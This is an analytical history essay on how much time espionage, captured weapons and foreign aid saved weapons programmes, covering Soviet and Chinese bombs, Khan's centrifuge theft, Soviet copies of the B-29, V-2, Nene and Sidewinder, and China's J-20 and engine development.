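The information Fuchs had sent was too old to do that. It helped to start the programme early, but it also kept good theorists busy with the Tube. It probably saved little or no time overall and may have slowed the work. Some of the lost time had nothing to do with spying. After the 1953 test, Sakharov imprudently announced a larger layer cake, and a government decree then committed the theorists to a project they never tested.

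### Did fallout give away the idea?

Hirsch and Mathews proposed that the Soviets learned the secret of the two-stage bomb from airborne debris of the American test of November 1952. Debris from a nuclear explosion contains traces of what happened inside the bomb, and they argued that this debris would have shown skilled analysts that something had compressed the fusion fuel very strongly. Bethe told them that this could "definitely" have helped the Soviets, who would have needed about three years to analyse the debris and build a bomb. The government adviser Vannevar Bush had urged the Secretary of State to postpone the test, and he later said he was sure that it had helped the Russians. Herbert York, a former director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, thought it very probable that the Soviet bomb would have come much later without American tests.

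Hirsch and Mathews admitted that they did not know whether the Soviets had used this information, and Time's *The Master Spy Who Failed* described the reviews of their account as mixed. Soviet documents that came out later count against it. A month after the American test, Beria, who still oversaw the nuclear programme, wrote that the Americans had apparently tested something of the layer-cake type, which suggests that nobody had told him of a new principle. In January 1954, 14 months after the test, Zel'dovich and Sakharov still did not see that radiation could provide the compression. According to Wellerstein and Geist, Soviet scientists remained unsure whether American bombs worked on the same principle even after they had designed their own.

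The Bend Bulletin's *Did a spy at Los Alamos give Soviets the H-bomb?* (2009) reported another claim, from the book *The Nuclear Express*, that a spy at Los Alamos had passed on the secret. Historians told the paper that the claim was sketchy but deserved investigation. Wellerstein and Geist found no sign in the Soviet records that scientists had any insight into the later American designs. They also point out that the Russian security services would have had a strong reason to claim credit, since that would have discredited Sakharov, who became a dissident.

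York's conclusion may still be partly right. American tests did speed up Soviet work, but the most important thing the Soviets learned from them was probably that a very powerful bomb was possible, which the United States revealed to everyone by exploding one.

Bethe said British scientists told him in 1960 that they got the idea for a two-stage bomb from debris of the 1955 Soviet test, some of which the United States had given them. Britain carried out its first fully successful two-stage test in November 1957, two years after the Soviet one. *The spark of the Super* (Chadwick, 2026), however, describes British progress as independent. Bethe was recalling a conversation from almost 30 years earlier, so the question remains open. If he was right, the debris saved Britain time without any theft.

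### Did the countries with the most secrets finish first?

The first five nuclear powers all built two-stage bombs, so we can compare how long each took to do so after its first fission test.

| Country | First fission test | First successful two-stage test | Interval (months) | Access to others' hydrogen bomb work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | July 1945 | November 1952 | 88 | None |
| Soviet Union | August 1949 | November 1955 | 75 | Fuchs's reports on the Classical Super |
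| Britain | October 1952 | November 1957 | 61 | Wartime work at Los Alamos, and perhaps Soviet debris |
| China | October 1964 | June 1967 | 32 | None known |
| France | February 1960 | August 1968 | 102 | A British hint in 1967, according to French participants |

If stolen or shared secrets explained the order, China would not have been the fastest. It needed less than half as long as the Soviet Union, and it overtook France although France had tested a fission bomb more than four years earlier. Bethe told Hirsch and Mathews that China's speed was "a puzzle to which I have no solution". An undiscovered spy could explain it, but so could several other things. Chinese theorists had started on the hydrogen bomb before their country tested a fission bomb, so the 32 months leave out part of their work. China also made the hydrogen bomb a high priority, while France did not for years. By 1964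 everyone also knew that hydrogen bombs worked, which nobody had known for certain in 1950.

France may have had help from Britain. Participants in the French programme, notably Pierre Billaud, have written that the British weapons scientist William Cook passed on information in 1967 that pointed them to the right two-stage design. France tested such a bomb the following year. If these accounts are right, France would probably have needed longer than 102 months on its own.

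The interval also depends on how long a government waited before making a serious effort. Truman issued his directive in January 1950, 33 months before the first American two-stage test. The Soviet decree came less than four weeks after Truman's directive, and the Soviet test followed 69 months later. By that measure, the Soviet programme took twice as long as the American one, despite having stolen American papers. The comparison is slightly unfair, because the Soviets tested a bomb that an aircraft could drop and the Americans did not test two-stage weapons of practical size until 1954. Measured to those 1954 tests, the American programme still took only about 49 months.

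### Britain, France and China build fission bombs

The same problem arises with the first fission bombs, where it is again better to count from the decision to build one.

| Country | Decision | First test | Months | Main outside help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | August 1945 | August 1949 | 48 | Spies, German uranium and chemists |
| Britain | January 1947 | October 1952 | 69 | Its own scientists' work at Los Alamos |
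| France | December 1954 | February 1960 | 62 | A few scientists' wartime work in Canada |
| China | January 1955 | October 1964 | 117 | Soviet plant, equipment and training until 1960 |

Britain had the best knowledge of the four. Its scientists had helped to design the American bomb and remembered how, which is more than a spy could pass on in documents. France had no comparable knowledge of bomb design, yet it took slightly less time. The French starting date is a matter of judgement, since governments in Paris moved towards the bomb by stages. A prime minister formally ordered preparations for a test only in April 1958, and counting from then gives 22 months.

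Like the Soviets, the British had to wait for plutonium. They first had to build reactors and a separation plant, which produced no plutonium metal until early 1952, a few months before Britain's first test. Knowing the design could not speed that up, but it saved Britain scientific effort and reduced the risk that the test would fail.

The Soviet Union helped China produce fissile material. Kroenig (2009) records in *Importing the Bomb* that between 1958 and 1960 Moscow supplied key components for a uranium enrichment plant at Lanzhou and a plutonium separation plant at Jiuquan, and trained Chinese technicians. It had also promised a sample bomb but refused to hand it over, and it withdrew its advisers in 1960. The Chinese finished the Lanzhou plant themselves. The plant produced its first weapons-grade uranium in January 1964, and China tested a bomb nine months later.

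China had help with the task that determined when it finished, but it still took the longest, probably because it was far poorer than the others and went through a famine in the middle of the project. Without Soviet equipment it would almost certainly have taken longer still, perhaps by several years, but no other country was similar enough for a comparison that would tell us how much longer. China still needed about 50 months after the advisers left, as long as the whole Soviet project took from August 1945.

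### How long does a bomb design take without secrets?

In the 1960s, American officials worried about which country would get the bomb next. To find out how hard a bomb was to design, the Livermore laboratory in California began the Nth Country Experiment in 1964. It hired two physicists who had just finished their doctorates and knew nothing about weapons. One later left and a third took his place. They had to design a working bomb using only published information. When they wanted to test a component, they described the experiment on paper, and laboratory staff who knew about weapons worked out what would have happened and told them.

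The physicists chose the more difficult of the two basic types of fission bomb. They finished in April 1967, after about three person-years of work spread over two and a half years. The laboratory's experts judged the design credible.

Judging by the experiment, a stolen fission design could save at most about two and a half years of work by a very small team by the 1960s, and a larger team might have been quicker. The theft would save no time overall if making the fissile material took longer than that, as it usually did. This limit may be too low for a real country, because the physicists did not have to make any components and learned the results of their imaginary tests from people who already knew how bombs behaved. The limit also does not apply to 1945, when much less had been published and design teams did not have the computers of the 1960s.

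### Pakistan and the Dutch centrifuges

The best-known nuclear theft after the Soviet one was of technology for making fissile material. Pakistan's leader, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, decided in January 1972 to seek a bomb, after his country lost a war with India. A few months later Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, took a job at an engineering laboratory in Amsterdam. The laboratory worked for the Dutch partner in Urenco, a British, Dutch and German consortium that uses gas centrifuges to enrich uranium for power stations.

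Khan had access to much that he should not have seen. He visited the enrichment plant at Almelo and in late 1974 helped translate German documents about a newer type of centrifuge. When he returned to Pakistan in December 1975, he took designs for more than one centrifuge and a list of the companies that supplied the parts and materials. The list was valuable because Pakistani industry could not make many of these parts, and Khan's agents now knew which European firms to ask. For several years they bought the parts fairly openly, because export controls were weak.

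Khan got his own laboratory in 1976 and built the enrichment plant at Kahuta. By his account, it first enriched a little uranium in 1978. It reached weapons grade sometime in the first half of the 1980s. Pakistan had the drawings, the suppliers and a man who had worked in the industry, but it still needed most of a decade to make bomb material.

Pakistan also had help from China. Between 1981 and 1986, Kroenig writes, China gave it a bomb design, a significant quantity of highly enriched uranium and enrichment technology. Chinese technicians stayed until an enrichment facility was fully working. Kroenig dates Pakistan's first assembled weapon to 1990, though other accounts put it several years earlier. Pakistan first tested a weapon in May 1998.

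This makes it difficult to say how much time Khan's theft saved. The obvious alternative was plutonium. France agreed in 1974 to build a separation plant for Pakistan but withdrew in 1978 under American pressure, and Pakistan did not have its own reactor for making weapons plutonium until 1998. If plutonium was the only alternative, Khan's drawings and the Chinese aid together saved about a decade. But if Pakistan could have developed a simple centrifuge by itself, the theft may have saved only a few years. And if China would have given its enriched uranium anyway, Pakistan could have assembled a first bomb or two without Kahuta, though it could not have built an arsenal.

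A reasonable guess is that Khan's theft let Pakistan produce its own enriched uranium roughly three to eight years sooner. That is more than Soviet spying probably saved on the first Soviet bomb, mainly because Khan stole the technology for the slowest step, enrichment. The guess is also much less certain than the Soviet estimate, because it depends on how hard it is for a country to develop a centrifuge alone.

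### Could Pakistan have managed without Khan?

Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, studied the history of centrifuges in 20 countries. He concluded that nearly all states could build the basic 1960s centrifuge without foreign help or export-controlled materials. According to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), he found that 14 countries had acquired centrifuges with minimal technical resources and staff.

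Gernot Zippe, an Austrian engineer whom the Soviets had captured, played a large part in the Soviet work that produced the basic gas centrifuge, and he later reproduced the machine at the University of Virginia. The National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* describes how the American government then paid Union Carbide to develop the Soviet design further, because it wanted to know whether other countries could do the same. By Kemp's account, a team of no more than 15 people mastered it within 15 months. Union Carbide thought that even a relatively underdeveloped country could secretly build an enrichment plant for a few weapons, but would need help from more experienced countries to do so quickly.

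That last judgement fits Pakistan well, though Khan could still have saved the country several years. An American company with 15 good engineers also had machine shops, suppliers and experienced colleagues nearby, which Khan's laboratory lacked at first. Building a working centrifuge is also only the first step, since a plant needs thousands of them running together for months.

Kemp's evidence nevertheless lowers the estimate of how much time the theft saved. Writers who assume that Pakistan would have had no centrifuges without Khan credit the theft with everything Kahuta produced. The same mistake probably explains a much larger claim about the Soviet Union. Nuclear Engineering International's *Tracking the technology* mentions analysts who believe that German scientists, through centrifuges and other work, accelerated the Soviet nuclear weapons effort by as much as five to ten years,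 but Kurchatov estimated that even the German uranium saved only one year.

### When help does not help

Khan later sold centrifuge technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea, which gives a rare chance to compare several buyers with the same supplier. Libya bought everything he had to offer, but after it gave up the project in 2003, inspectors found much of the equipment still in its packing crates (Hymans 2012, *Botching the Bomb*). Iran got its centrifuges to work, but took 25 years to start accumulating uranium, which was still below weapons grade. A 2007 American intelligence estimate had suggested that Iran might be able to produce nuclear weapons as early as 2009.

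Hymans believes that such cases are typical. Seven countries started dedicated weapons projects before 1970, and all succeeded, in about seven years on average. Of the ten that started after 1970, only three had succeeded by 2012, and they took about 17 years on average, even though far more nuclear knowledge was available by then. He blames bad management by the rulers of states with weak institutions, who bullied their scientists and put politics before competence. In 1987 Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who ran the Iraqi programme, asked the head of the centrifuge team how long the first machine would take. The team leader thought it would take two years but said one, and was given 45 days. In the rush that followed, the expensive rotor cracked on its first run.

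The difference between seven years and 17 cannot all be due to management. Countries with strong industries tended to go first, and those that came later had to hide their work from inspectors and suppliers. Hymans replies that export controls became a serious obstacle only in the 1990s, long after the slowdown began. That is a fair answer on controls, but three successes are too few to separate the effects of bad management from those of a weak industrial base.

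In an earlier article, *Proliferation Implications of Civil Nuclear Cooperation* (2011), Hymans went further and argued that outside help can slow a weapons programme. Yugoslavia received generous civil nuclear aid from the United States, the Soviet Union and western Europe, with few conditions. According to Hymans, the foreign contacts its scientists made through this aid made it easier for them to object to official plans or leave the country, and the programme collapsed sooner as a result. The political scientist Alexander Montgomery also concluded that nuclear assistance impedes programmes, partly because suppliers often do not pass on the practical skill that the equipment requires. Another researcher, Philipp Bleek, found in some of his statistical models that countries with civil nuclear aid were less likely to get the bomb, but he suspected that a factor missing from his data was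 responsible.

This mechanism applies much less to theft than to open cooperation, because stealing drawings does not give the rest of the staff a chance at careers abroad. Libya's crates are more relevant, because a country that steals technology also needs people who can use it.

### The evidence that help works

Kroenig reached the opposite conclusion from Hymans by looking at a narrower kind of aid. He counted only significant amounts of weapons-grade material and help with designing weapons or building plants for enrichment or plutonium separation. He compared countries year by year from 1945 to 2000. In a given year, a country that had received such aid was about eight times as likely to acquire nuclear weapons as an otherwise similar one that had not. Among the 18 countries that were trying to acquire them, those that had received such aid were more than four times as likely to succeed.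 Industrial capacity mattered more than aid, raising the likelihood about thirtyfold.

These figures cannot be converted into time saved. If an unaided country trying for the bomb had a constant 3% chance of getting it each year, it would wait 33 years on average. An aided country with more than four times that chance would wait about eight. The 25-year difference is not a believable estimate of the time aid saved. The yearly chance is so low partly because the data include many years of half-hearted effort and several programmes that never succeeded.

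The sample is also small. Only three of the nine countries that got the bomb in this period had received aid of this kind: China, Israel and Pakistan. Suppliers may have picked countries that were likely to succeed anyway. Kroenig tried to correct for this by matching aided countries with similar unaided ones, and the effect became larger. But he could match them only on things he had measured, such as income and rivalry with other states, and these did not include a government's determination. He also says Egypt failed because nobody would help it, but his own list includes French help to Egypt with plutonium separation in 1980.

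His data are even less informative about theft. The Soviet Union counts as a country without assistance, even though it used spies. The data list France and China as Pakistan's suppliers but omit the designs that Khan took from the Netherlands.

Israel's programme shows why a willing supplier can save more time than theft. In 1958 Israel had a small research reactor and an atomic energy commission. France then built it a large reactor and a separation plant at Dimona, trained its scientists, gave it a weapon design and let its observers attend French tests. Israel assembled its first weapon in 1967. In almost every other programme, building the plants that make the weapons material took most of the time. France built those plants for Israel, which spies could not have done.

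## How long did it take to copy a captured or purchased weapon, and has it become harder?

Nuclear spies mostly delivered documents, but between 1944 and 1958 the Soviet Union also obtained several complete foreign weapons, which its engineers could take apart and measure. These cases have firmer dates than most espionage because historians know roughly when each original and each copy entered service. How long the Soviet Union would have taken to develop similar weapons without the originals is still a guess.

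### The B-29 and the Tu-4

In 1944 several American B-29 bombers made emergency landings in the Soviet Far East. The Soviet Union was neutral in the war against Japan, so it interned the aircraft, and it refused American demands to return them. Three went to Moscow, where engineers at Andrei Tupolev's design bureau took one apart, used another for test flights and training, and kept the third intact for reference. In mid-1945 Stalin ordered Tupolev to set aside his own design for a comparable bomber, the ANT-64, and copy the B-29.

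The Tu-4, the Soviet copy of the B-29, first flew on 19 May 1947 and was in large-scale service by 1949. Soviet mills rolled aluminium in metric thicknesses that did not match the American gauges. Thicker sheet would make the bomber heavier and thinner sheet would make it weaker, so the engineers had to rework much of the structure. Factories also had to learn to make new alloys. About 900 factories and institutes took part and produced 105,000 drawings. The prototype weighed only 340 kg more than a B-29, a difference of less than 1%. Tupolev did not copy the engines, because a Soviet engine already in development was good enough.

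Boeing's B-29 took about 25 months from the order for prototypes to the first flight, and about 44 months to enter service. The Soviet copy took about 23 months to fly and roughly four years to enter service, so copying the B-29 took about as long as developing it. Mansfield and colleagues found that imitation also took about as long as the original development for some of the civilian products they studied.

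Copying still probably saved time, because Soviet industry had little experience with pressurised cabins or remotely controlled guns, which would have slowed work on Tupolev's own bomber, the ANT-64. Tupolev's next successful bomber, the Tu-16 jet, entered service in 1954, five years after the Tu-4. The saving was probably less than five years, because without Stalin's order the bureau would have spent the late 1940s on the ANT-64. Two or three years is a reasonable guess, but it can't be checked because the ANT-64 was never finished.

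By 1949 the B-29 was five years old, and the United States already had a much larger bomber, the B-36. Tupolev enlarged the Soviet copy of the B-29 into the Tu-80 and then the Tu-85, but the government cancelled both. The Tu-95, a long-range bomber with turboprop engines, entered service in 1956, about a year after the American B-52. The Soviet Union was now much less far behind than it had been with the B-29, although the B-52 was faster than the Tu-95.

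### The V-2 and the R-1

In July 1945 Soviet troops took over the area around Nordhausen, where Germany had built its V-2 ballistic missiles. The Americans had already removed parts for about 100 rockets, and most of the leading engineers had left with them. Soviet specialists set up institutes nearby and hired Germans who had stayed, notably the guidance expert Helmut Gröttrup, to reconstruct the drawings and assemble rockets. On 22 October 1946 Soviet forces deported more than 2,000 German specialists from many industries, including Gröttrup's group, to the Soviet Union.

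In the autumn of 1947 the combined team launched V-2s it had assembled largely from German parts. The Soviet-made copy, the R-1, first flew successfully in October 1948, and the army accepted it in November 1950. Much of the delay came from materials. Boris Chertok, who had run one of the institutes in Germany, recalled that the V-2 contained 86 kinds of steel and that in 1947 Soviet industry could match only 32. Rubber seals and plastics caused similar trouble.

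The deported Germans helped most at the start. When an early rocket flew far off course in 1947, two of them traced the fault to vibration that disturbed the guidance system. The Soviet government later kept the Germans on an island in Lake Seliger, away from Sergei Korolev's main design team, and never built the rockets they designed there. Most of them had gone home by the end of 1953.

Korolev's R-2, which had about twice the range of the R-1, entered service only a year after it, but that gap is not a measure of the time the V-2 saved the Soviet Union, because the R-2 grew out of the copy. The German army's development time is a better guide. The army began work on liquid-fuelled rockets in 1932 and first flew a V-2 successfully ten years later, while the Soviet Union flew its copy a little over three years after reaching Nordhausen. The difference of almost seven years is probably an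 overestimate of the time saved, since any follower after 1944 knew that such a rocket worked and had some rocket experience of its own.

In August 1957 the Soviet Union successfully tested the R-7, the first intercontinental ballistic missile. The United States had taken the better share of the German engineers and rockets, so the Soviet lead had more to do with the priority each country gave to long-range missiles than with what each had taken from Germany.

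### The Nene, which Britain sold

The first Soviet jet fighters used copies of German wartime engines. In 1946 the British government allowed Rolls-Royce to sell the Soviet Union the Nene, one of the most powerful jet engines in the world, with more than twice the thrust of those copies. The Soviet Union bought a few dozen Nenes and smaller Derwents, but had no licence to manufacture either.

The MiG-15 fighter prototype flew in December 1947 with a British-made Nene jet engine. Vladimir Klimov's design bureau had a copy of the engine, the RD-45, in production in 1948, and the MiG-15 entered service the next year. The turbine was the hardest part to copy because its blades needed an alloy that stayed strong when very hot. Metalworkers had to learn how to make this alloy, even though chemists could identify what was in it.

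The American firm Pratt & Whitney had a licence for the Nene and help from Rolls-Royce, and its version also entered service in 1949, in the Panther naval fighter. The Soviet Union therefore seems to have lost little time by copying the engine without a licence. Although Britain led in the engine, its own first Nene fighter, the Attacker, reached squadrons only in 1951.

Klimov soon enlarged the engine into the VK-1, which gave about 20% more thrust and powered an improved MiG-15 from 1950. The leading Soviet alternative, by Arkhip Lyulka, had produced little more than half the Nene's thrust in tests in 1947. The purchase therefore probably saved at least two years on a fighter of this class, but it did not determine how later Soviet engines were designed. Lyulka and another designer, Alexander Mikulin, were already working on slimmer engines with axial compressors, and Mikulin's powered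 the MiG-19 and Tu-16 in the mid-1950s.

### The Sidewinder and the K-13

The American Sidewinder, in service from 1956, was a small air-to-air missile that steered towards the heat of a target's engine. On 24 September 1958 Taiwanese pilots fired Sidewinders at Chinese MiG-17 fighters. According to the usual account, one missile stuck in a MiG without exploding, and China passed it to the Soviet Union after some delay. Another account credits Stig Wennerström, a Swedish air force officer who spied for Moscow, with handing over the plans, and both accounts may be true.

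Soviet engineers were testing the K-13, their copy of the Sidewinder missile, in 1959, and it entered service in about 1960. The Sidewinder was easy to copy because its designers had kept it very simple. It had few moving parts. Small wheels on the tail fins, spun by the passing air, stopped it from rolling. Gennady Sokolovsky, a Soviet missile designer, compared studying it to a university course.

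Copying the Sidewinder to make the K-13 may have saved the Soviet Union less time than the speed of the copying suggests. A larger Soviet missile, the K-8, was already in development, and a heat-seeking version of it entered service in the early 1960s. So the Soviet air force would soon have had a heat-seeking missile anyway, though probably not one light enough for its small fighters. American engineers kept improving the Sidewinder, and Soviet short-range missiles did not clearly overtake it until the R-73 of the mid-1980s.

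| Original and copy | Original obtained | First working copy | Copy in service | Original in service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B-29 bomber, Tu-4 | 1944 | May 1947 | 1949 | 1944 |
| V-2 missile, R-1 | 1945 | October 1948 | November 1950 | September 1944 |
| Nene engine, RD-45 | 1946–47 | By 1948 | 1949 | 1949, in an American fighter |
| Sidewinder missile, K-13 | 1958 | 1959 | About 1960 | 1956 |

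The bomber took much longer to copy than the small missile, although both copiers had a complete example to work from. We would expect this if complexity slows imitation.

### The argument that copying has become harder

Gilli and Gilli (2019), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, argued that a rising power could copy foreign weapons cheaply and quickly before the First World War but no longer can. Most scholars of international relations had assumed that it still could. Gilli and Gilli accepted that China might catch up, but not at a fraction of the cost and time the leader had needed.

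They first point to how many things can go wrong. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s, tens of thousands in the 1950s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. Each part has to work with the others, so the number of possible conflicts grows faster than the number of parts. The American F-4 fighter of 1958 had about 1,000 lines of software, and the F-35 of 2015 had 5.6 million. Small errors also matter more. A stealth aircraft is shaped and coated to reflect little radar, but three screws that stick out by less than an eighth of an inch can make it visible again.

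Modern weapons are harder to copy for two reasons. First, an imitator needs far more expertise and facilities of its own than before, and these must be more specialised. Car makers could switch to aircraft engines during the First World War because they could use much the same tools and skills. A modern car plant has no use for supersonic wind tunnels or stealth coatings, so a strong civilian industry helps much less. Second, the knowledge has become tacit, meaning that it is hard to write down, and is spread across large organisations. About fifty engineers designed the first American stealth fighter, the F-117, while more than 6,000 worked on the F-35. A defector or a stolen file can reveal only a small part of what such a large group knows.

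In one example, an American spy ring led by John Walker helped the Soviet Union learn how the US Navy made its quiet submarine propellers, but Soviet milling machines were not accurate enough to use the information. This held the Soviet Union back only until it illegally bought more accurate machines from the Japanese company Toshiba.

### Battleships and stealth fighters

Gilli and Gilli tested the argument on two pairs of rivals. In 1906 Britain commissioned HMS *Dreadnought*, a fast, all-big-gun battleship that made every older battleship obsolete. Germany had been building modern warships for only a little over a decade, and its navy had neglected turbines and long-range gunnery. Germany still matched the new type within three to five years. The steelmaker Krupp produced 6-inch armour about as strong as British 8-inch plate, and German firms were building good turbines by 1910 or 1911.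 At the Battle of Jutland in 1916, 2.45% of British shells and 2.3% of German ones hit.

China had far more help in trying to match the F-22, the stealth fighter that the United States put into service in 2005. It had foreign investment, Russian and Israeli technology, and the wreck of an F-117 shot down over Serbia in 1999. According to Gilli and Gilli, its hackers also broke into Pentagon servers in 2007, 2009 and 2011 and gained access to some 50 terabytes of data, including stealth fighter designs. Yet the Chinese J-20, begun in the late 1990s, entered service only in 2017. Gilli and Gilli judged it inferior to the F-22, chiefly because it was easier to detect from the side and rear and had weaker engines.

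Part of this contrast disappears after accounting for how long the originals took. Britain designed and built *Dreadnought* in about two years, so Germany needed at least as long as Britain, and perhaps more than twice as long. The F-22 and the J-20 each took about twenty years. Relative to the leader's development time, China was no slower than Germany, or than Tupolev with the B-29. However, the J-20 was a less complete match, and a leader cares about the lag in years, which rose from between three and five to at least twelve.

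Germany and China also started with different industrial strengths. Gilli and Gilli treated both as weak in the relevant industry, but Germany had Krupp and a chemical industry that led the world, while China in the 1990s could build only fighters based on Soviet designs from the 1950s and 1960s. A country with weak industry would have struggled to copy *Dreadnought* in 1906 as well. Some of the difference between the two cases may therefore reflect the copying country's industrial strength rather than the period.

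Their cost evidence is also weaker than it looks. They quote estimates of $100–120 million for a J-20 and $143 million for an F-22 and conclude that China saved only 14–20%, but those figures imply 16–30%. The figures are also prices per aircraft, which are a poor measure of what China saved on research. An American study of the cost of restarting F-22 production, which had stopped in 2011, is more persuasive. It put the cost at about $10 billion, even though the United States owned every drawing.

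### What the critics said

The article drew published replies, including one by Horowitz, Pasandideh and colleagues (2019), in *Correspondence*. In The Diplomat's *Is China’s Path to Military Parity With the US* (2019), the political scientist Robert Farley wrote that it was important enough to upset accepted ideas about how weapons spread. But he pointed out that China was ahead of every country except the United States in stealth. If copying no longer helps, it is hard to see how China passed countries such as Russia, which had much more experience with combat aircraft.

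Gilli and Gilli answered him in The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019). They stressed how slowly stealth had spread, even though a Soviet physicist had published the theory behind it in 1962 and American engineers had written about it since the 1980s. They added that a second-best stealth aircraft may be of little use in combat, because small flaws can still make it show up on an enemy's radar. This is a good answer about who would win a fight, but it does not settle whether foreign technology helped China build the J-20 sooner, since China could have gained many years and still been behind.

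Testimony to the USCC, which advises the US Congress on China, supports that possibility. The testimony, *Factors influencing the advancement of China's military technology*, attributed better Chinese weapons mainly to improved manufacturing combined with foreign components and technology, some of it obtained through espionage. On this view, stolen designs help if the factories are good enough to use them, which fits Gilli and Gilli's theory better than their conclusion about China.

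### Did stolen F-35 data speed up the J-20?

Chinese hackers almost certainly sought American fighter data. In 2016 Su Bin, a Chinese businessman, pleaded guilty in an American court to helping them steal files on military aircraft. The case covered the F-22, the F-35 and a transport plane. It is much less certain what Chinese designers did with such files.

Data stolen from 2007 onwards came too late to save the J-20's designers the early work. They started in the late 1990s and were testing a prototype by about 2010, so they must have fixed the basic shape some years before that. The data could have helped with sensors, coatings and later versions, or with the smaller J-35, which looks more like the F-35. The F-117 wreck came early enough to influence the J-20, but it was an older and very different aircraft. The Aviationist's *Let's Talk About Reports That China Used Stolen U.S. Military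 Technology* (2023) adds that blueprints for a few core technologies would hardly let a rival build an equally advanced aircraft. No public evidence supports a particular number of years saved.

### Russian fighters and Chinese engines

China's copies of Russian fighters are a closer parallel to the Tu-4, because Chinese engineers had the whole aircraft and, for a time, Russian instructors. China bought the Su-27 in the early 1990s and then assembled it under licence as the J-11. In 2004 it broke the licence agreement so that it could build its own version. At one point the Chinese engines reportedly needed an overhaul every 30 flying hours, compared with every 400 for the Su-27's engines. China copied the J-15 from a prototype of a related naval fighter that it had bought in Ukraine. The J-15 could take off from a carrier with only half its fuel or four missiles.

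In 2016 China bought 24 Su-35s, an advanced Russian development of the Su-27. Gilli and Gilli took this as further evidence that China could not build an equal aircraft, though they admitted that the reasons for the purchase were unknown. But in 2020 the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence research institute, reported that China had begun to build "a clear technical lead over Russia" in most aspects of combat aircraft, according to FlightGlobal. This came nearly thirty years after China got its first Su-27s, and Russia's tight budgets made it easier to overtake.

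Engines held China back longest. Its WS-10, a turbofan intended to replace Russian imports, first ran in the 1990s and drew on a Western civil engine. Factories built several hundred in the early 2010s, but the first J-20s flew with Russian engines, and a J-20 with Chinese engines did not appear in public until 2021. By then China had owned examples of the Russian engine for almost thirty years, whereas Klimov had put a copy of the Nene into production within about two years.

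This comparison supports Gilli and Gilli better than their battleship example does, because it concerns the same kind of machine. Modern turbine blades have internal cooling channels, and makers often grow each blade as a single metal crystal. Cutting a blade open reveals the channels and the crystal, but not the casting process that produces them reliably. Lack of money was not the main problem either. Gilli and Gilli estimate that China spent about $22 billion on fighter engines between 2010 and 2015. An unnamed military source in the South China Morning Post's *Is China’s W-15 engine to power J-20 stealth fighter jet nearing completion?* gave a much higher figure for jet engines, at least $129 billion over a decade.

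### Where China stands in 2026

The J-20 was always meant to have a stronger engine, the WS-15, which should let it fly faster than sound for long periods without an afterburner. The F-22 could do this in 2005. One WS-15 exploded in a ground test in 2015. Kadidal and Narayanan's *Chinese WS-15 engine prepared for mass production* reported that an official of China's state engine company said in March 2023 that the engine was ready for mass production. Narayanan's *China thrusts forward on military aero-engine development* (2024) reported that by July 2024 the gap between Chinese and foreign military engines had started to narrow, but that China still had much to do.

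In January 2026 the manufacturer released pictures of an upgraded fighter, the J-20A, with what looked like WS-15 engines. Army Recognition's *China’s J-20A stealth fighter finally flies with WS-15 engines* noted that it was in the yellow primer typical of production or acceptance flights. But the two J-20As from an operational brigade that rehearsed for the Zhuhai air show on 4 December 2026 still had WS-10s. Newdick (2026), in *China’s Upgraded J-20A Stealth Fighter Makes Its Zhuhai Debut*, wrote that the WS-15 might be having problems, or that the latest WS-10s might be good enough. Chinese state media favour the second explanation. A commentator quoted by Li (2026), in *China’s state media gives key details on China’s upgraded J-20A*, said that the J-20's domestic engines already allow sustained supersonic flight. If they do not, China is still more than twenty years behind the F-22 in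 that capability.

China is no longer behind the F-22 in numbers. American factories built fewer than 200 F-22s before production ended. The Mitchell Institute, an American air power research group, estimated in 2025 that China was making 120 J-20s a year, according to The Strategist's *Rising dragon, slumbering Sam*. RUSI's Justin Bronk expects about 1,000 to be in service by 2030, according to Defence Security Asia's *China on Track to Deploy 1,000 J-20 Stealth Fighters by 2030*. Bronk (2026), *The evolution of Russian and Chinese air power threats*, concludes that Chinese air power in 2025 posed a fundamentally different level of threat to American dominance than it had in 2020.

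Gilli and Gilli's 2019 assessment is therefore out of date, although their explanation may still be right. China spent about two decades building factories, engine makers and design teams, as they said an imitator would have to. Its designers are also moving beyond existing foreign models. The Pentagon's 2025 report on China's armed forces noted that two stealth aircraft with new tailless designs had appeared, according to TWZ's *Chinese Fighter Jet Exports Set To Grow Significantly*.

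## Why do stolen plans often fail without the people who used them?

Gilli and Gilli blamed slow copying partly on tacit knowledge, an idea from the chemist Michael Polanyi. He summarized it as "we can know more than we can tell" (quoted in Dennis, *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*).

A thief who has only the plans must recreate the skill of the people who used them. How long that takes depends on the thief's absorptive capacity, a term Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal popularised in 1990 for an organisation's ability to use outside knowledge. They argued that this ability grows out of what the organisation already knows. Engineers who have built similar things can guess what a drawing leaves out, while beginners may not notice that anything is missing.

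When plans and people arrive together, it is hard to tell which mattered. Cases in which the plans came first or alone are more informative.

### Silk, steel and cotton

By the early seventeenth century, mills in northern Italy were using water power to twist raw silk into thread. A book by Vittorio Zonca, published in 1607, included an engraving of such a machine, and the Bodleian Library in Oxford soon had a copy. No English manufacturer seems to have built a successful mill from it. In about 1716 John Lombe, who had worked in a failing silk mill in Derby, went to Piedmont. By the usual account, he got into a mill there, made drawings in secret and came home with several Italian workmen. He and his half-brother Thomas had a large mill running in Derby by about 1721. But the engraving's limits may not explain the delay. England grew no silk of its own, and perhaps few people had wanted to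 try.

Later in the century, foreigners were copying Britain, but spies who did not know the trade often failed to understand what they saw. France went on recruiting skilled British workers despite a British law of 1719 that tried to stop them from taking their trades abroad, according to Routledge, the publisher of J. R. Harris's *Industrial Espionage and Technology Transfer*. One of the chief recruiters was John Holker, a Catholic exile from near Manchester. ERIH's *On Early Technology Transfer* describes how he spent decades collecting samples, tools and workmen for the French government.

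Steel gave the French particular trouble. In the early 1740s Benjamin Huntsman of Sheffield began melting steel in closed clay pots, which made it much more uniform. French experts visited English works in the 1760s and tried many times to make good steel at home. But France made little steel of Huntsman's kind until an English steelmaker, James Jackson, settled near Saint-Étienne after 1814. According to the Society for the History of Technology's *John R. Harris*, Harris thought that much of a nation's industrial genius lay with its lower-ranking workers. Having able scientists working on steel may have made the French government less eager to hire the English furnacemen who knew how to make it.

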